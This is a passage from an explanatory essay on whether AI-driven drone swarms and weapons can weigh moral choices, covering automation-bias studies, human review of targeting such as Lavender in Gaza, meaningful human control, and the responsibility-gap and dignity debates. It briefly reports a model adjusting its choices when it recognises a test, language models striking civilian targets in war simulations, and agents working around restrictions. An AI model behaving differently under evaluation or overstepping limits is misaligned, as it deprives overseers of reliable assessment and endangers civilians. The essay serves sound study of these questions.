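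Good test results are open to doubt for a similar reason. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, draws on Anthropic's published assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of the transcripts from one set of audits, investigators found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and letting that shape a substantive choice, compared with 32 per cent for the earlier Claude Opus 5. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

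Developers of office software can compare test results with millions of real sessions, as Hsu and Arnesen did. Nobody can ethically do the same for attacks near civilians. A rescue service, however, can let a model make recommendations during real floods while people decide, then compare the model's recommendations with their decisions.

### The case for training weapons to a moral standard

David Omand, a former director of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, thinks it should now be possible to train an AI to act ethically, as he writes in *Drone warfare with a moral code* (Engelsberg Ideas). In 2014, he chaired a commission which concluded that nobody could program autonomous weapons for ground operations to comply with the Geneva Conventions, but advances in AI since then have changed his mind.

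Omand argues that the judgements the law of war already requires of a commander before an attack are "weighted trade-offs", not mysterious intuitions. Commanders could set the weights in advance and adapt them to each operation, as they do with rules of engagement. The software would apply the weights and log them, so others could check and challenge the decision. A soldier who decides in three seconds under fire leaves no such record. Omand expects fewer errors as a result, though he doesn't claim that the machine would be a moral agent.

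Much of this is true of an explicit formula, but a language model doesn't contain one. No single number inside it represents the value of a civilian's life, so a commander can't raise that value and read off the result. A developer can only train or instruct the model and then watch what it does. Its written reasoning isn't a dependable log either, as the nuclear games showed, and on *MoReBench* the quality of models' reasoning was only loosely related to the quality of their final answers. An explicit formula does provide a dependable log, but an engineer must set its weights before anyone knows the circumstances, and a flexible model was supposed to remove that difficulty.

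The prediction of fewer errors could prove correct, but like claims about recognition software, it needs to be tested by direct comparison with people. Until the software does better in such a comparison, Omand's case justifies research but only weakly supports deployment. Anthropic's refusal to supply Claude for fully autonomous weapons was also based on reliability, which may improve.

Omand also argues that when a hypersonic missile or a drone swarm is seconds from a ship, no person has time to assess it, so the machine has to decide. He adds that the sea poses easier ethical problems than a crowded city. Together, these points limit his argument, because a ship defending itself against missiles in open water has to react fast but has few moral considerations to weigh, and it can do this with simpler software than a language model. In a city there are far more considerations, and a language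 model needs time to weigh them.

### Thinking time on a small computer

How long a language model takes to write out an argument depends on the computer that the drone can carry. In the simplest design, the computer must read all the numbers that make up the model for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes. A model with 70 billion numbers, compressed to half a byte each, takes up 35 gigabytes. A computer that reads 200 gigabytes a second can therefore write about 5.7 tokens a second, so a 500-word argument, or roughly 670 tokens, would take nearly two minutes. A drone flying at 15 metres a second would cover about 1.75 kilometres in that time.

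A model with 8 billion numbers would finish in about 13 seconds on the same computer, and some larger designs save time by reading only part of the model for each piece. Using a smaller model may reduce moral skill less than one would expect. On *MoReBench*, OpenAI's open model with 20 billion numbers scored higher than its open model with 120 billion in all five areas. The researchers suspect that small models score well partly because they write out more of their reasoning, which satisfies more criteria. The extra writing would use up some of the time saved. When the researchers adjusted the scores for length, the largest model came first in four of the five families they compared.

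The swarm could also send its questions to a large computer on the ground, which might answer in seconds, but only while the connection holds. Or the rescue service could do the slow reasoning before the flood, using the best model available to look for cases that its policy doesn't cover, and load only the finished priorities onto the drones. This avoids the delay, but the drones then can't reason about anything that the planners and the model both overlooked.

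### What the evidence supports, task by task

A single answer to whether AI can weigh moral considerations would hide large differences between tasks. DARPA's ASIMOV programme (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) aims to develop benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military task is and how ready an autonomous system is to perform it. Dropping supplies in an empty field and attacking a vehicle beside a market would then get different ratings, even if the same swarm did both.

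There is fairly good evidence that current language models can help people draft and criticise a rescue policy. Readers rate the models' advice highly, and the models tested in 2025 usually avoided recommending anything harmful. They missed nearly half of the considerations that experts listed, but people writing a policy over several weeks have time to notice the gaps.

Current models also show promise in applying an agreed policy to short, clearly described cases. The triage experiments show that instructions can steer a model's choices, and a rescue service can test whether the answers change with the wording before relying on them. But the experiments used written scenarios, in which someone had already decided which facts to include. They do not show whether a model would set the right priorities from a drone's own incomplete data in a flood unlike any in the tests.

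Current models have failed outright in tests of some abilities. Most of the models Cheung and colleagues tested changed their decisions when the wording changed. Each of the three models Drinkall tested struck civilian targets in some of its runs, and more recent agents have sometimes worked around restrictions when they should have stopped. These failures occurred in particular models under particular conditions, and a better model could overcome them.

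An army that wanted to rely on a newer model would still have to show that the model avoids civilian targets reliably. Thirty runs of Drinkall's experiment without a strike on a civilian target wouldn't be enough, just as 140 avoided collisions couldn't establish a very low failure rate for drones. To rule out a breach rate of one in a thousand with 95 per cent confidence, the army would need about 3,000 runs without a breach, in conditions that the model couldn't tell apart from real ones.

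Proportionality judgments are even harder to test because there is often no agreed correct answer. Testers can check whether a model detects a school next to the target, whether it gives the same answer when asked again, and how often experienced commanders agree with its answers. A model could pass all of these checks and still give too little weight to civilian lives if the commanders did too.

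## Does adding a human decision-maker make the outcome better?

If software can't be trusted to weigh a moral choice, the obvious safeguard is to have a person approve its proposals. Whether this improves the outcome depends on how many of the software's mistakes the person catches and how many new ones they make.

Suppose software makes 100 recommendations to a rescue supervisor, and 10 of them are wrong. The supervisor spots 5 of the 10 but also overrules 9 of the 90 good ones, so the swarm makes 14 mistakes instead of 10. The same result can be more acceptable in war, where some mistakes are much worse than others. If all 100 recommendations are to attack, and overruling one means holding fire, the supervisor spares 5 people who should never have been targets and lets 9 lawful targets go. Many people would accept that exchange. A supervisor who approves everything corrects none of the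 10 mistakes.

### Random advice in a simulated drone strike

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked 558 people to make simulated drone-strike decisions with advice from a robot. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, each marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say whether it had been marked enemy or civilian. The robot agreed or disagreed at random. Participants then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile.

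The researchers reminded participants that a mistake could kill children, and the robot told them it was fallible. Nobody learned during the task whether an answer was right.

| | First experiment (135 people, laboratory) | Second experiment (423 people, online) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Kept their answer when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
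| Correct before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

After a disagreement, people in the second experiment did worse than the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin. They would have done better to ignore the robot, because its opinion contained no information. The robot's appearance made little difference. A talking humanoid changed people's answers in 67.9 per cent of disagreements, and a plain machine that displayed its verdict in a text box did so in 65.1 per cent.

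But the participants didn't know that the advice was random. They were only about 55 per cent confident in their first answers, and those in the second experiment rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, so it was reasonable for them to reconsider. If the robot had been right nine times out of ten, the same deference would have made them more accurate. The experiment therefore shows that people may fail as a safeguard by not noticing when advice is worthless, not that they rely too much on good advice. Holbrook and colleagues add that their task doesn't resemble real military procedures, and that future studies should include people with relevant expertise.

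### Too much trust and too little

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when there is reason to doubt it. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. An AI system or a human analyst then recommended an answer, which was randomly right or wrong, and most participants could then change their own answer.

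People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 per cent chance of switching their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25 per cent for people who knew a little more and fell to 16 per cent for those who knew the most. A little knowledge of AI therefore seems to make people rely on it more than no knowledge does. However, these figures include switches from a wrong answer to a right one, so the people who switched most often didn't necessarily make the most mistakes.

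In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, the cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8 per cent of the time and the public about 18 per cent, after adjusting for other differences between the groups. A good reviewer should rely more on a well-tested adviser, and the cadets switched their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI may explain the difference between the groups, but can't prove it.

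They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which probably overstates people's distrust. The percentage appears to be a share of all the easier trials with AI advice. Only about half of those trials contained correct advice, so people would have had to reject nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. The figure is more plausible if it includes people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

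People have died because crews trusted automated systems too much and because they trusted them too little. In 2003, errors in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn note that the crews' established practice was to default to the automatic settings. In 1988, the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output. Telling crews to question automated systems more would have helped in the Patriot cases but might have made the Vincennes error more likely.

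More accurate software doesn't solve the problem either. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. Suppose one program is wrong in 20 cases out of 100 and its reviewer catches 12, leaving 8 mistakes. A second program is wrong in 2 cases out of 100, but its reviewer has stopped looking closely and catches one mistake in ten, leaving 1.8 on average. The second program still gives the better outcome, but its reviewer improves that outcome very little.

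### Advice about values

Many of a swarm's choices have no answer that a reviewer could look up, unlike whether an aircraft is friendly. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied one such choice in *Robots in the moral loop*. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked in a command-and-control exercise, 41 with a robot adviser and 21 with a human one. They were then given five options in an imaginary war. These ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians, with about 6 million deaths, to the reverse, with about 4 million.

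After the cadets had chosen, their adviser recommended minimising total deaths, and 30 of the 62 changed their choice. The adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths, and 28 of those 30 changed again. Just over half of the 30 returned to their original choice. Robot and human advisers had almost the same influence.

Changing one's mind after hearing a good argument is reasonable, and some cadets might have changed their answers even without advice, since no group answered the question a second time without receiving advice. But a supervisor who approves a swarm's plan after reading only the case for it may be repeating the software's priorities. Tossell and colleagues recommend presenting the competing values together. On the flooded river, the screen would show both the expected number of extra lives saved at the factory roof and the much greater danger to the woman on the car.

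### Twenty seconds for a target

A well-known account of hurried human review comes from the war in Gaza. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on Lavender, an AI system the Israeli army used to mark people as suspected militants. In an extract published by Longreads (2024), a source described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, only to check that the target was male. The army didn't require officers to check thoroughly why the machine had chosen someone. Common Dreams quotes a source who handled dozens of targets a day and felt he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

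According to Fortune (2024), the report said that Lavender's list had at one point included as many as 37,000 people, and that Israeli intelligence knew the system was only 90 per cent accurate. The sources were all anonymous, and Fortune couldn't verify their accounts.

The Israeli military says an authorised intelligence officer must approve any target an analyst identifies, and its regulations don't permit technology to identify targets in place of humans. In a reply quoted by The Conversation, it said analysts "must conduct independent examinations". Kahn and colleagues think early reports that reviews lasted seconds were probably wrong. Citing the Washington Post, they say the use of Lavender instead reflected how much confidence commanders required before an attack.

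Both accounts could be true, because the IDF describes its rules while the anonymous officers describe what they did. The public evidence doesn't establish how long a typical review took. In *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, RUSI suggests that automation bias, fatigue and pressure to approve large numbers of targets are likely explanations if the checks did last less than a minute.

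GRIP (2025), a Belgian peace research institute, reports that another Israeli system, Habsora, generated up to 100 targets a day, whereas human analysts had identified about 50 a year. One officer would need about 26 eight-hour days to review 37,000 people at 20 seconds each, and about 770 days at ten minutes each. An army that wants ten-minute reviews must employ many more reviewers or shorten its list. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) argues that tools like these could be a useful starting point if enough analysts investigated each suggestion further.

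Giving a human reviewer more time helps only if the reviewer checks something relevant. Suppose 10 of every 100 people on a target list aren't militants, and 8 of those 10 are men. Confirming that each target is male removes 2 mistakes and leaves 8, whether the check takes 20 seconds or an hour.

The United States has also sped up its targeting. Kahn and colleagues describe reports that, in the 2026 war against Iran, the American Maven Smart System brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Commanders could use the time saved to examine each target more carefully or to attack more targets.

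### One person and a hundred robots

A swarm could put a single operator under similar pressure. The best field evidence comes from OFFSET, a DARPA programme that held its final exercise at an army urban training site in November 2021. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that a single human can.

The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and chose tactics, such as surveying a building. Software then selected suitable ground robots and drones, which planned their own routes. Sensors recorded signs of strain, and an algorithm classed the commander as overloaded in 3.2 per cent of 12,181 estimates. Adams says in The Engineer's *100-strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person* that workload crossed the overload threshold frequently, but only for a few minutes at a time.

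The exercise is good evidence that a trained person can direct a hundred robots outside a laboratory, although it involved only two commanders, both from the team that built the system. It is much weaker evidence that one person can review a hundred robots' moral choices. Printed tags stood in for civilians, enemies and explosives, and the software looked up what each tag meant, so nobody had to work out whether a man was surrendering or a silent casualty was still alive.

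If 100 drones share one operator and each asks one such question every ten minutes, the operator has six seconds per question, with no time for breaks or for watching the rest of the operation. If a proper answer takes a minute, each drone can ask only once every 100 minutes.

Drones' questions don't arrive evenly, so some have to wait even when the operator has enough time overall to answer them all. If questions arrive at random and each takes a minute to answer, the average wait in minutes is *r* ÷ (2 × (1 − *r*)), where *r* is the share of the operator's time spent answering. With five questions every ten minutes, *r* is 0.5 and the average wait is half a minute. With nine, *r* is 0.9 and the average wait is 4.5 minutes. In a real flood the waits would probably be longer, because one bank of smoke or one failed bridge would make many drones send questions at once.

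Changes in swarm size also affect the operator. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people short clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and participants had to say what colour it had been. Adding two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy, but adding eight lowered it. Even after a small reduction, people reported a higher workload than when the number had stayed the same. The task measures people's capacity to keep track of drones, but operators would not really have to do it because software could report a missing drone automatically. Hunt and colleagues consider it impractical to define one manageable swarm size for all tasks.

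Some developers want the software to take over tasks when an operator's heart rate, eye movements or brain activity suggest overload. Longo warns that operators may not understand why control has shifted, and that employers could later use the data to judge operators' fitness or decide promotions. Another risk is that the software takes over when the choices are hardest, because difficult choices are one cause of overload.

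### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for the way the person nearest an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure that many others helped to cause. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the human protects the system, and the organisations behind it, from blame.

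Suppose an operator with six seconds per question approves dropping a flotation pack, and it injures a swimmer the camera missed. The log records the operator's name, the time and the word "approved", but not that 40 other questions were waiting, that a manager had assigned 100 drones to one person, or that the supplier knew the camera performed badly in glare. If the rescue service dismisses the operator and changes nothing else, it punishes someone who had little chance of preventing the accident, and the next operator is likely to make the same mistake.

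Requiring a human in the loop can make this worse. Longo cites Green (2022), which suggests that such requirements may encourage rubber-stamping and shift responsibility from designers and institutions to frontline staff. A *responsibility gap* exists when a machine causes harm and no person can fairly be held responsible. Human approval can hide this gap because investigators can name the approver in their report.

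Operators can still deserve blame, for example if they ignore a clear warning because they are watching football. Longo therefore wants investigators to distinguish between operators who were overloaded or lacked the skill, those who culpably broke a rule, and those who reasonably disagreed with the rule. These cases call for different responses, such as more staff, discipline or a better rule. Even operators who did nothing wrong may feel guilt after watching casualties up close without being able to help them.

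### What makes human control meaningful?

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for *meaningful human control*. They adapted the conditions from a theory of when people control their own actions, so neither involves pressing a button.

The first condition, *tracking*, requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The drone that photographs a bridge and flies away from the people stranded on it fails this condition, because the rescue service wanted the photograph to help people. Longo explains that tracking can fail because the software has the wrong facts, for instance when smoke hides the people, or because it detects them but doesn't respond to what the service values.

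The second condition, *tracing*, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, what effects it may have and their own part in causing them. If a supplier set the school's priority at 4 and nobody in the town knows what the number does, the town's supervisor doesn't meet this condition. An official who compared the results of setting the priority at 4 and at 1 before approving it could meet the condition.

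On this theory, human approval of each action is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. A swarm could deliver life jackets without such approval and still meet both conditions. But if an officer approved every strike after checking only that the target was a man, the system might meet neither. The theory also doesn't require one person to oversee everything, an arrangement armies have rarely had. Longo cites research by Ekelhof showing that militaries already divide targeting among many people, none of whom has full control at any point.

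But the tracking and tracing conditions are hard to measure. The theory doesn't specify how closely a system must track human reasons, or whose reasons count when a commander and the people living below the drones disagree. An engineer in another country might understand a swarm well enough to satisfy the tracing condition but have no way to stop it. Some scholars whom Longo discusses would therefore also require that operators and affected communities be able to challenge the system's outputs and purposes. Longo leaves open how to tell meaningful control from a procedure that only looks like it.

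### Approving a triage category from a distance

Longo's example of remote triage shows how a system can keep a human in the loop and still deprive that person of control. The supervisor sees a category and a confidence score for each casualty on a screen. The score is based on measurements that movement, blood, dirt and skin tone can disturb. In one study Longo cites, a drone's heart-rate estimates were off by 14.3 beats a minute overall, and the method failed completely in a third of recordings.

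Among 30 casualties, a failure rate like that would leave about ten without a heart-rate reading. A display that combines all the evidence into one score may not show which ten. The supervisor approves a category for each casualty, and the log records the approvals but not the missing readings. If one of the ten dies while waiting, the log would make the supervisor appear responsible.

Better displays alone won't solve this, because the log may still record only approvals. Longo recommends that screens show uncertainty and areas the sensors can't reach, that logs record the reasons available to the supervisor at the time, and that public accounts of a disaster report what the system couldn't detect. Otherwise, the official history could omit people under rubble, as the map could.

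Some evidence supports keeping people involved. Longo reports that in triage experiments by van den Bosch and colleagues (2025), having software advise people or take on tasks they delegated preserved engagement and ethical compliance better than fully autonomous triage did. Most research of this kind uses simulated injuries and small samples, so it can't show how many more real casualties would survive.

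### When human review adds something

A reviewer needs enough time to examine the case and answer before the drone must act. Rescue services and armies can measure how much time reviewers need by giving them realistic cases with known answers, varying the time limit, and finding the point at which extra seconds stop improving accuracy. If reviewers need 90 seconds and the drone must act within 20, asking for approval won't provide a proper review.

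The reviewer also needs information that didn't come from the software. A rescue supervisor can phone a resident or ask an ambulance crew what they see, but a supervisor who only looks again at the thermal image the software misread is likely to make the same mistake. In the town where a classifier flagged 95 fighters and 495 civilians, a reviewer with independent information who was right nine times out of ten would approve about 86 of the fighters and 50 of the civilians, while one who trusted the classifier would approve all 590. Reviewing all 590 people for ten minutes each would take about 98 hours.

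Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think for themselves before they receive the machine's advice. That may help, but their participants had already recorded an answer when the robot disagreed, and most still changed it. A stronger arrangement would keep the reviewer's first answer and send any disagreement with the machine to a second person who has seen neither answer. Reviewers also need practice without the software. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports that people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away.

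Reviewers must be able to refuse, and the refusal must take effect. If a weapon fires unless somebody objects within six seconds, an overloaded operator approves by default, so it should fire only if somebody explicitly approves. Managers can weaken the power to refuse without changing the software, for example by setting a quota for approvals or by making an officer justify each refusal but not each approval. A very low refusal rate could mean that the software is excellent or that nobody is checking. Planting known mistakes in exercises would help to tell which, since a reviewer who approves 80 out of 100 of them provides little protection.

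Finally, the swarm should send operators few questions. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) describes an experiment in which operators' heart rate and skin response stayed fairly stable when the swarm needed little help with a task, but their stress rose when part of a task failed and they had to step in again. Software can reduce the load by combining related questions, so that 30 drones that encounter the same smoke send only one question. But operators who have too little to do may stop paying attention, and Longo warns that people who rarely handle hard cases lose the skill to judge them. Quiet periods are a good time for operators to practice on such cases.

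Referring few cases to the operator has another drawback. The software refers a case only when it detects a reason for doubt, so if it misses a man lying still in brown clothes, it reports an empty field without alerting the operator. The operator should therefore also receive a random sample of the cases the software didn't refer, perhaps five in every hundred, with enough time to check them properly.

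## Would delegation be wrong even if the machine judged as well as a person?

People need to check a swarm's decisions because its software makes mistakes, and that reason would weaken if the software improved. Some philosophers think it would still be wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill. *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, tests that view with a hypothetical soldier who attacks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time and a machine that does so 5 per cent of the time. Over 1,000 attacks, the soldier would make 200 such mistakes and the machine 50. Anyone who still prefers the soldier has to explain what could matter more than avoiding 150 attacks on the wrong target.

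Nobody has shown that such a machine exists. But imagining one helps to separate objections to today's machines from objections to any machine.

### Could machines behave better than soldiers?

Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), argued that robots will eventually act more ethically in battle than soldiers do, though not perfectly. A robot doesn't have to shoot first to protect itself, and it feels no fear or anger. It also need not do what people often do under stress, which is to fit new information to what they already believe, a tendency that may have contributed to the Vincennes disaster. Robots working alongside soldiers could also record and report crimes, and soldiers who knew this might behave better.

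Arkin's evidence about soldiers comes mainly from a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on soldiers and Marines in Iraq. About 10 per cent said they had mistreated noncombatants, by hitting or kicking them or damaging property unnecessarily. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so.

| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
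| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they didn't know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

These figures suggest that judging "as well as a person" may be a low standard, but they come from one country's forces in one war and don't show how often soldiers killed people unlawfully. The survey also suggests that clearer instruction from superiors might be a simpler remedy than robots. More than a quarter of the soldiers and a third of the Marines did not agree that their superiors had made clear that they must not mistreat noncombatants.

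Removing emotion wouldn't remove every motive for killing civilians. Arkin lists a dozen such motives and calls them alien to artificial intelligence. They include revenge, but also the belief that killing civilians will help win the war. Software could reach the same conclusion by calculation if its cost function rewarded the result. The language models in Drinkall's simulated wars struck civilian targets without revenge as a motive.

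The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) noted that claims that autonomous weapons reduce the risk to civilians remained contentious because no evidence supported them. Another argument for these weapons is that armies have a duty to protect their own soldiers. The ICRC replied that remotely controlled weapons also protect soldiers, so the argument supports autonomy only when people can't react quickly enough, as in missile defence.

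Arkin's argument therefore depends on an uncertain prediction. If the prediction comes true, it will be hard to argue against using the machines, unless there is an objection to them other than the number of mistakes they make.

### The responsibility gap

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The aircraft may, for example, have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would be charged with a war crime, but Sparrow argues that here there would be nobody to charge:

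1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. When a highly autonomous weapon kills wrongly, it is unfair to blame its programmers or its commander, and meaningless to blame the machine.
3. Armies therefore may not use such weapons.

The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft sometimes attacks the wrong targets. They also can't predict everything it will do if it learns from experience, and Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their adult children do. The commander's orders influenced the aircraft but didn't determine its choice. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless because it can't suffer. If engineers built one that could suffer as people do, it would have a moral claim on us, and sending it to war would be no better than sending a soldier.

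Sparrow argues that accepting responsibility for a death is the least an army owes its enemies, and that the dead soldiers' relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders don't fully control them, but too young to be responsible for what they do.

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use the same comparison against him. The Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group in central Africa, abducted and armed children, and its leader, Joseph Kony, was plainly responsible for the killings they carried out. Similarly, someone who lets a learner drive unsupervised is responsible if the learner crashes. An army that releases a machine it knows to be unreliable can't escape responsibility on the grounds that the machine acted independently.

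Simpson and Müller accept that some deaths could still be nobody's fault. Engineers design a bridge to withstand certain loads and floods, and they may have done nothing wrong if a flood expected once in 300 years destroys it. A weapon would have a similar standard of reliability, which might allow it to attack one civilian for every 100 combatants. If the regulators, engineers and officers had all done their jobs, nobody would be to blame for that civilian's death.

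This sounds callous, so Simpson and Müller set two conditions. The weapon must put enemy civilians at less risk than an all-human army would, and the risk must be as low as technology allows. To explain why this would be fair, they extend an example by the philosopher James Lenman in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so that 40 are expected to die.

| Policy | Risk to each person afterwards | Expected deaths |
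|---|---|---|
| Equal reduction | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Some people lose | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Unequal reduction | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

One policy makes a million people five times as likely to die in order to protect the rest. A second makes everyone safer, though some more than others. Simpson and Müller say that an autonomous weapon that met their conditions would be like the second policy, because it would take the attacker's soldiers out of danger and reduce the danger to enemy civilians.

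Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, disputes Sparrow's claim that the commander lacks control. A commander who sends a drone to patrol a region controls whether there is any risk of it bombing a vehicle, though not which vehicle it bombs. Himmelreich compares the commander to a killer who uses a machine that kills one of two captives at random. The killer is obviously responsible for the death, despite not controlling which captive dies.

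A commander with good intentions is not like that killer, so Himmelreich adds a second case. A mountain rescue commander sends rangers to an injured climber, knowing the danger, and both the climber and a ranger die. Even if the decision was reasonable, the commander has to explain it and may owe the families an apology. This kind of responsibility gives relatives someone to question, but perhaps not everything Sparrow wants for them. The drone's commander would answer for taking, say, a 1 in 10,000 risk that the drone would attack surrendering soldiers, not for deciding to kill these particular soldiers.

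Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, asks why that difference should matter. An engineer who releases an autonomous vehicle without trying to foresee the dangers is to blame if it injures someone. Anyone who uses a machine carelessly or maliciously is likewise responsible, so a responsibility gap can arise only when everybody took proper care. Königs concludes that such gaps wouldn't encourage carelessness. He adds that an army can show respect for dead enemies in other ways, such as building a monument, and that saving one life matters more than expressing respect.

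Champagne objects in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* that a responsibility gap that bothers nobody makes no sense. That may be true of the phrase "responsibility gap", but it doesn't show that closing the gap would justify losing a life. Champagne and Tonkens suggest in an earlier paper, *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, that a person of high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. Somebody would then have to answer for every death. But a general who volunteers for this hasn't necessarily done anything wrong, and could become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for the people who did.

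Sparrow's argument is therefore a good reason to make someone answer for releasing a weapon, but not to reject a machine that would wrongly kill fewer people. Better technology could narrow the responsibility gap by making weapons more predictable, or widen it by giving them more freedom. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that responsibility gaps exist and say the real problem is building machines whose risks are morally acceptable.

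The responsibility gap matters less when a swarm attacks objects. If it destroys the wrong empty warehouse, the army can compensate the owner without finding anyone to blame. However, many military objects have people in or near them, and the gap matters as much when a strike on a truck kills its driver as when the swarm targets a soldier directly.

### Human dignity

The objection from dignity concerns the person who dies, whether or not anyone is to blame:

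1. Killing someone in a degrading way is wrong, even if the law permits killing them.
2. Letting a machine decide to kill someone is degrading, because nobody considers whether that person has to die.
3. It is therefore wrong to let a machine decide, however accurate it is.

Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, warned in 2013 that letting robots kill people "may denigrate the value of life itself". In a 2016 talk, which the ICRC quotes, he said the victims become "zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons". The philosopher Peter Asaro, quoted in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), also appealed to dignity in calling for a ban.

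*Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* prefers this objection to arguments about distinguishing civilians from soldiers because it would still hold if recognition software improved. Campaigners who talk only about civilians also seem to imply that it is acceptable for machines to kill any number of soldiers.

The usual reply is that armies already kill people without considering whether each one has to die, as when a gunner shells a trench. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to a later article by Sparrow, calls the difference between autonomous and accepted weapons illusory. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, note that critics have struggled to explain why it matters whether a machine or a human kills a soldier.

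According to *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, supporters of a ban need to find a feature that all autonomous weapons and no other weapons have, and that always violates dignity. Such a feature is hard to find. If it is that nobody sees the victim, long-range artillery has it too. If it is that a device selects the victim without a person's decision, landmines have it too. If it is that the victim merely fits a description, "signature strikes" have it too, even though people chose the targets.

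Critics can consistently answer that those killings are wrong too, and most countries have banned anti-personnel mines. But their objection is then to impersonal killing in general, and a ban on autonomous weapons would still allow much of it.

Dignity might even be a reason to delegate to the machine. *Human dignity and autonomous robotics* points out that imprecise weapons have left many people to die slowly and in agony, and asks whether precise weapons that kill instantly would be an improvement.

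Amanda Sharkey (2018) names Dieter Birnbacher, who wrote the chapter *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?* (2016), among the critics of relying on dignity. She separates three types of objection to autonomous weapons: that they can't comply with the law, that killing requires human judgement, and that they could make the world less stable. Dignity belongs to the second type. A campaign that relied on dignity alone would therefore give up the other two, which don't depend on what "dignity" means.

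How much dignity can justify depends on how good the machine is. Suppose an army uses soldiers instead of a machine that would make 150 fewer mistakes. The enemy fighters are spared a degrading death, but most of them still die, and the soldiers attack 150 more people who should never have been targets. Even if we compare complaints one person at a time, as Scanlon's theory does, someone who is wrongly killed has a stronger complaint than someone who is lawfully killed in a degrading way. But if the machine and the soldiers make equally many mistakes, no such complaint counts against using soldiers, and dignity could justify using them even if it is only a modest reason.

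The dignity objection is about people, so it applies to an attack on an object, such as a radar station, only when people are in or near it. The ICRC considers this concern most serious for weapons that target people directly.

### Moral judgement and the right reasons

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser (2015) offer two objections that they think will apply to every future machine. Philosophical Disquisitions sets out the first as follows:

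1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if that judgement can be written down as a complete set of principles.
2. Moral judgement can't be written down in that way.
3. A machine therefore can't exercise moral judgement.

Purves and colleagues draw on the philosopher John McDowell, who argued that any written moral code, however careful, will sometimes seem wrong when applied mechanically. For example, an army might permit attacks on enemy supply trucks unless civilians are aboard. That rule would allow an attack on a truck that has stopped to shield refugees from gunfire. The army could add an exception for that case, but the rule would still allow an attack on a truck towing an ambulance.

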